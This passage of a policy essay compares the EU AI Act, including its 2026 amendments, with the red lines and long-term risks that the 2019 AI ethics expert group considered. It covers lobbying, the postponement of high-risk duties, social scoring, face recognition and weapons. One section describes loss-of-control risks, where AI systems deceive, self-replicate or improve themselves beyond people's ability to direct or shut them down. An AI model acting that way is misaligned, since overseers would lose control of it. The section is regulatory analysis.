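None of this shows that the Guidelines caused the law. Civil society members of the group were demanding legislation as soon as the Guidelines came out. In BEUC's *AI ethic guidance a first step*, Ursula Pachl said that ethics "are not enforceable protections" and that mandatory rules had to follow. The Commission might have responded to that pressure even without guidelines to draw on.

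### The evidence for delay

The most specific evidence comes from Klöver and Fanta, who report that the group broke off its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared the Guidelines would not be ready in time. They say this work was still completely on hold when the Guidelines appeared, and that the interruption suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. Their source is probably Pachl, who shared responsibility for the recommendations, since the passage follows their interview with her, but they do not attribute it to her.

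In this case, work on ethics did displace work on law for about five months. This left the group less time to argue about legislation and may have made its proposals vaguer, but it still delivered its recommendations in June 2019, the deadline the Commission had set. Klöver and Fanta give an ordinary explanation for the interruption, which is that the group had two reports due within a year and put off the second to finish the first.

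The pilot of the Guidelines' checklist is better evidence that the Commission chose to wait. FERMA's *The Ethics Guidelines*, a briefing from the European federation of risk managers, described the pilot as central to deciding how to regulate. It added that the Commission intended to be cautious and planned a conference for around June 2020, after the pilot. Smuha approved of this approach, contrasting it with "rushing into a regulatory process". So at least some people around the Commission saw voluntary testing as a stage to complete before legislating. Smuha also pointed out that the Commission never declared a moratorium on new rules and was meanwhile speeding up reviews of existing laws to check that they were adequate for AI.

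The dates alone cannot show whether the Guidelines delayed binding law. The law came after the Guidelines, as it would have if they had prepared it or if they had held it up for a year or two before the Commission acted anyway. Telling these apart would require knowing what the Commission would have done without the expert group. An internal plan for an earlier law, shelved until the Guidelines were ready, would be strong evidence of delay, but none has come to light.

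Any delay was probably short. The Commission that appointed the group was due to leave office in 2019, and the European Parliament faced elections that May, so a law proposed in late 2018 would have had little chance of passing before the vote. Metzinger himself had looked to the next Commission for convincing red lines. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years after the Guidelines, but the EU institutions then took more than three years to negotiate it and bring it into force. If companies hoped that an ethics debate would prevent regulation, it did not, though they may have gained some months or a milder law.

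### Standards, the code and the 2026 postponement

Critics made similar complaints about the AI Act after it passed, because much of its detail still had to be written. A company that follows the official technical standards for high-risk AI can presume that it meets the corresponding legal duties, so whoever writes the standards has a large influence on what the law requires. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55 per cent of the 143 members of the European standards committee for AI came from companies or consultancies. That is a larger share than business had on the expert group by any count.

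In April 2025 the same organisation and the German group LobbyControl criticised the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Nearly 1,000 participants took part, but the companies that make the models also had separate workshops with the experts in charge. The Commission justified this by saying that the code was mainly addressed to these companies. Smuha had defended industry's seats on the expert group in much the same way. The argument is stronger for the code, because the Act's duties are binding and companies cannot remove them by weakening the code, although they can still influence how demanding those duties are in practice.

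The clearest case of delay came in 2026. Under the original Act, most duties for high-risk systems would have applied from August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026), and the Council had already committed to accepting it.

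The official explanation for the amendment was that the technical standards, national authorities and assessment systems needed to apply the Act were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The legislators maintained that the amendment would not lower the level of protection.

A coalition of nine organisations rejected this in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, both long-standing critics of industry's role in EU AI policy. They argued that the Commission should have addressed the lack of readiness with guidance and better-funded authorities. They also said it had relied heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry without a robust impact assessment. They feared that companies had learned to treat the period after a law passes as a second chance to fight it. They acknowledged that some proposed cuts had failed. For example, companies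 that decide their own system is not high-risk must still enter it in a public database, though with less information.

Legislators delayed the law by moving a date written into it. Establishing this delay therefore requires no guesswork about what would otherwise have happened, unlike the case against the Guidelines. But legislators justified the move by citing unfinished standards and missing authorities, so "ethics washing" is the wrong term for it. Business members held most of the seats on the committee whose standards were late, which invites suspicion that they slowed the work, but membership figures can't show that they did. Companies that wanted a clear route to compliance also had reason to finish the standards quickly.

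The critics' most concrete objection is that the new deadline of 2 December 2027 gives companies a reason to launch early. Systems already on the market by then may avoid the full high-risk duties unless their makers substantially modify them, so the postponement could become a lasting exemption for some products.

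## Which red lines and long-term risks did the AI Act take up?

EU legislators later banned several uses that the expert group had declined to rule out. Article 5 of the AI Act lists prohibited practices, and a company that engages in one can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The table compares the Act with the five subjects that the December 2018 draft listed as critical concerns. The article numbers follow the law as amended in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke sets out the changes in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). "High-risk" uses are legal but carry duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight.

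| Subject | Banned | Regulated | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Scores that lead to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment (Art. 5(1)(c)) | Credit scoring and exam marking, as high-risk uses (Annex III) | Scores that harm nobody |
| Face recognition | Live use by police in public, with three exceptions (Art. 5(1)(h)) | Delayed or private identification, as high-risk uses | Use solely for national security |
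| Covert AI | Deception that causes significant harm (Art. 5(1)(a)) | Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI (Art. 50) | Cases where it is obvious |
| Autonomous weapons | Nothing | Nothing | All exclusively military systems (Art. 2(3)) |
| Long-term risks | Nothing | Loss of control over the most capable models (Art. 55) | AI consciousness and suffering |

### Social scoring

The scoring ban covers only AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The score must also lead to bad treatment that either happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

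In December 2018, the expert group worried mainly about public authorities grading people's morals. The Commission's 2021 proposal was also limited to public authorities, according to slides published by the Council of the European Union. The final ban covers companies as well, and the score need not concern morality. A landlord whose software rejected applicants because of their behaviour on social media could fall under it.

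The law is also stricter about consent. Under the December 2018 draft, a city could have defended scoring every resident's integrity partly by asking for their consent, but the Act's scoring ban has no exception for consent. If the city used neighbours' complaints to decide who got a nursery place, it would be treating people badly in a context unrelated to the complaints, whatever purpose it had published.

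In another respect the law is weaker than the draft. The draft's "never" applied to the scoring itself, while Article 5 applies only once a score leads to bad treatment. A government could grade its whole population and not break Article 5 until it acted on the grades, although data protection law would probably stop it sooner.

Legislators resolved the group's difficulty with school examinations by classing AI that marks students' work as high-risk but legal. It stayed legal because a mark used within education does not normally meet the conditions of the ban.

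### Face recognition

The ban on live face recognition is narrow. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, stresses that four things must coincide: the system identifies people remotely, in real time, in a publicly accessible space, and for law enforcement. Even then, police may use it where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
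- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

A country that wants to use these exceptions must first pass its own law. Its police must assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete everything if it is refused. Two trained people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The forum expects practice to differ between countries, since each chooses which exceptions to allow.

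The Act is stricter in one respect than the group's December 2018 draft. The draft gave fraud detection as an example of when identifying people might be desirable, but fraud is not among the crimes in Annex II of the Act.

Much of the automatic identification on Metzinger's reported list remains legal. Police can film a crowd and run face recognition on the recording later. A shop can scan its customers for its own security because it is not acting for the police, though data protection law still applies. Both are high-risk uses, and the 2026 postponement delayed most of the duties on them until December 2027.

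The distinction between live and delayed identification is hard to reconcile with one of the main reasons for the ban. In its guidelines, the Commission warned that a feeling of constant surveillance could discourage people from exercising their freedom of assembly. Someone who fears being recognised at a demonstration has little reason to care whether the police identify them that afternoon or the next morning. Live identification carries a further danger because officers can act on a false match immediately. That may justify stricter rules for live identification, but not the much looser treatment of recordings.

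Legislators also banned building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, and using biometric data to infer individuals' race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. The second ban has an exception for sorting biometric data in law enforcement. The group had also named automatic lie detection as a concern. The Act's closest ban covers AI that infers emotions at work or in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Police lie detectors are legal but classed as high-risk systems.

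### Covert AI

Legislators turned the concern about covert AI into a duty to disclose. Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, requires companies to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly learn they are dealing with AI no later than the start of the interaction, so letting people ask is no longer enough.

The duty has two exceptions. Companies need not tell people what would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty also does not cover systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, unless the public uses them to report offences. The group had written that people should "always" know when they are dealing with a machine. The law does not go that far, but an ordinary company can no longer pass a machine off as a human caller.

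Article 50 also covers AI-generated content. People who publish deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) must generally disclose that the content is artificial. Developers must mark their systems' output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. Under the text Parliament adopted, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), developers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine for failing to mark output is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, less than half the maximum for a prohibited practice.

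### Autonomous weapons

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The exclusion therefore covers an arms company's autonomous weapons as well as an army's.

The exclusion also weakens the other red lines, because it covers national security as well as defence and applies to the whole Act, including Article 5. An intelligence service could run live face recognition in public, or score people by their behaviour, without breaching the Act, though other laws might still forbid it. The system would have to serve national security "exclusively", so one that the police also used for ordinary crime would fall under the Act.

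Some members of the expert group had wanted to leave weapons to national governments, which are responsible for national security under the EU treaties. This explains the AI Act's exclusion of weapons better than Metzinger's suspicion of the arms lobby, for which he gave no evidence, though both explanations could be true.

International law has not filled the gap. In November 2026, governments at the UN agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules would be binding. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty. The expert group had backed a call for a legally binding position in 2018.

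### Bans beyond the original list

Legislators also banned practices that are not on Metzinger's reported list. One ban covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, and another covers exploiting people's age, disability or social situation to similar effect. A third prohibits using AI to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime.

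The 2021 proposal had four prohibitions. The final Act has more, and *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) divides them into absolute and relative ones. In 2026, legislators also prohibited AI that produces child sexual abuse material, and AI that produces realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. These bans took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

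A general image generator can be misused to undress someone in a photograph, and a ban on every system capable of this might remove most image generators from the market. Legislators therefore wrote a prohibition that can work for general-purpose software. Companies may not sell a system if it is intended for such material, or if it produces the material foreseeably and repeatably and the company has not taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) suggests measures such as cleaning training data, training the system to refuse, and filtering its output. A user breaks the law only by generating the material on purpose.

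The nine organisations behind EDRi's position paper accepted that the harms were real but called the new bans rushed. They objected that legislators had put them into a bill meant to simplify the Act, although Article 112 already provides for regular reviews of the prohibitions. They also complained that companies can still export AI systems that are illegal in the EU. The omission of exports predates the Act. Even in the leaked early version of the Guidelines, the group listed uses that should not happen "on EU-territory" but did not mention sales to other countries.

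### Self-improving AI and loss of control

The Act deals in some detail with one of the three long-term risks from the December 2018 draft, general AI that improves itself. It does so through its category of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which covers the most capable general models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations to train it. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The examples of systemic risks in recital 110 include models that copy themselves or train other models.

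The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific and requires signatories to assess four risks for every such model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists deception, self-replication, self-improvement and AI that creates or improves other AI on its own among the possible causes. This covers most of what the expert group wrote in its explanatory note on self-improving AI and then removed from the Guidelines.

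Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but each company proposes and justifies its own standard, which the Commission can question. Still, no provision prohibits a company from building self-improving AI.

The definition of a general-purpose model leaves another gap, because Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that plans to release a model has to deal with its risks, but a model kept for a company's own research might never come under these duties. Self-improvement would probably start with such a model, because before selling their best systems, companies would use them to design the next ones.

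The group noted in its final Guidelines that many people considered general AI and the other long-term concerns unrealistic. Self-improving AI has since become harder to dismiss as unrealistic. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had found a way to cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

The gain was small, and people chose the problem AlphaEvolve worked on, whereas the expert group had described a system that improves itself without supervision. But at least one leading laboratory now uses AI to help develop its more powerful successors, which was the first part of the scenario.

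The Act has no separate rules on artificial moral agents, the second long-term risk, but it places every duty on a person or organisation. A company could not escape those duties by arguing that its system had acted autonomously. In principle, this addresses the group's concern about accountability, but it does not ensure that anyone could predict or correct the system's judgements.

### Artificial consciousness

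No provision of the Act addresses AI consciousness or suffering. The Act defines a "serious incident" by harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, so the suffering of an AI system would not count. The code mentions non-human welfare as an example of a risk companies may need to consider, but this most naturally refers to animals.

Metzinger wanted much more. In *Artificial suffering* (2021), he called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. It would start out strict, and researchers would gradually refine it as evidence and ethical arguments improved. According to an interview published by the Sentience Institute (2022), a research organisation that studies the moral status of AI and animals, his general principle is to always err on the side of caution when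 suffering is at stake.

The Act could not impose such a moratorium in its present form. Article 2 excludes AI developed solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market, and those are the activities Metzinger wanted to stop. If conscious AI is possible at all, a company could create it in a laboratory and the Act would not require the company to tell anyone that the system was conscious.

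Some companies now treat the question as open. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly in case the models' welfare matters. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer.

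A leading developer now has a policy based on the possibility that its models feel something, so artificial consciousness deserved more than half a footnote in the Guidelines. The company's uncertainty resembles the reasoning on the subject that the expert group removed. That uncertainty is not evidence that the models feel anything, and the members who found the idea unrealistic in 2019 may turn out to be right.

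### Restored or still negotiable?

The Act can be read as restoring the red lines. Legislators named particular uses, prohibited them and attached large fines, none of which the expert group had done in the Guidelines. Legislators have also shown that they can add to the list of prohibited uses when a new abuse appears.

On the other reading, the red lines remain negotiable because they have exceptions. Lawyers can argue over whether a score was "disproportionate", a search "strictly necessary" or a safety measure "reasonable". *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the banned practices as inherent violations of fundamental rights, but also says that applying Article 5 requires assessing each case individually. The Act contains no general ban on covert AI, and its prohibitions leave out weapons altogether.

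The first reading fits better for scoring, and the second for face recognition. Every prohibition needs interpretation, so a case-by-case assessment proves little by itself. For scoring, the assessment determines whether a practice falls under the ban, whereas a court can approve live face recognition that the law otherwise prohibits if the purpose is serious enough. Metzinger had objected to this kind of weighing of benefits. But under the Guidelines a company could judge its own trade-offs, while under the Act police who want to use live face recognition must persuade someone independent.

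Metzinger made his main public comments on the Act in a July 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, when it was still a proposal. No detailed assessment by him of the final text is known. After the interview, legislators extended the scoring ban to companies and added the rules on general-purpose models, but they kept the exclusion of autonomous weapons that he had criticised.
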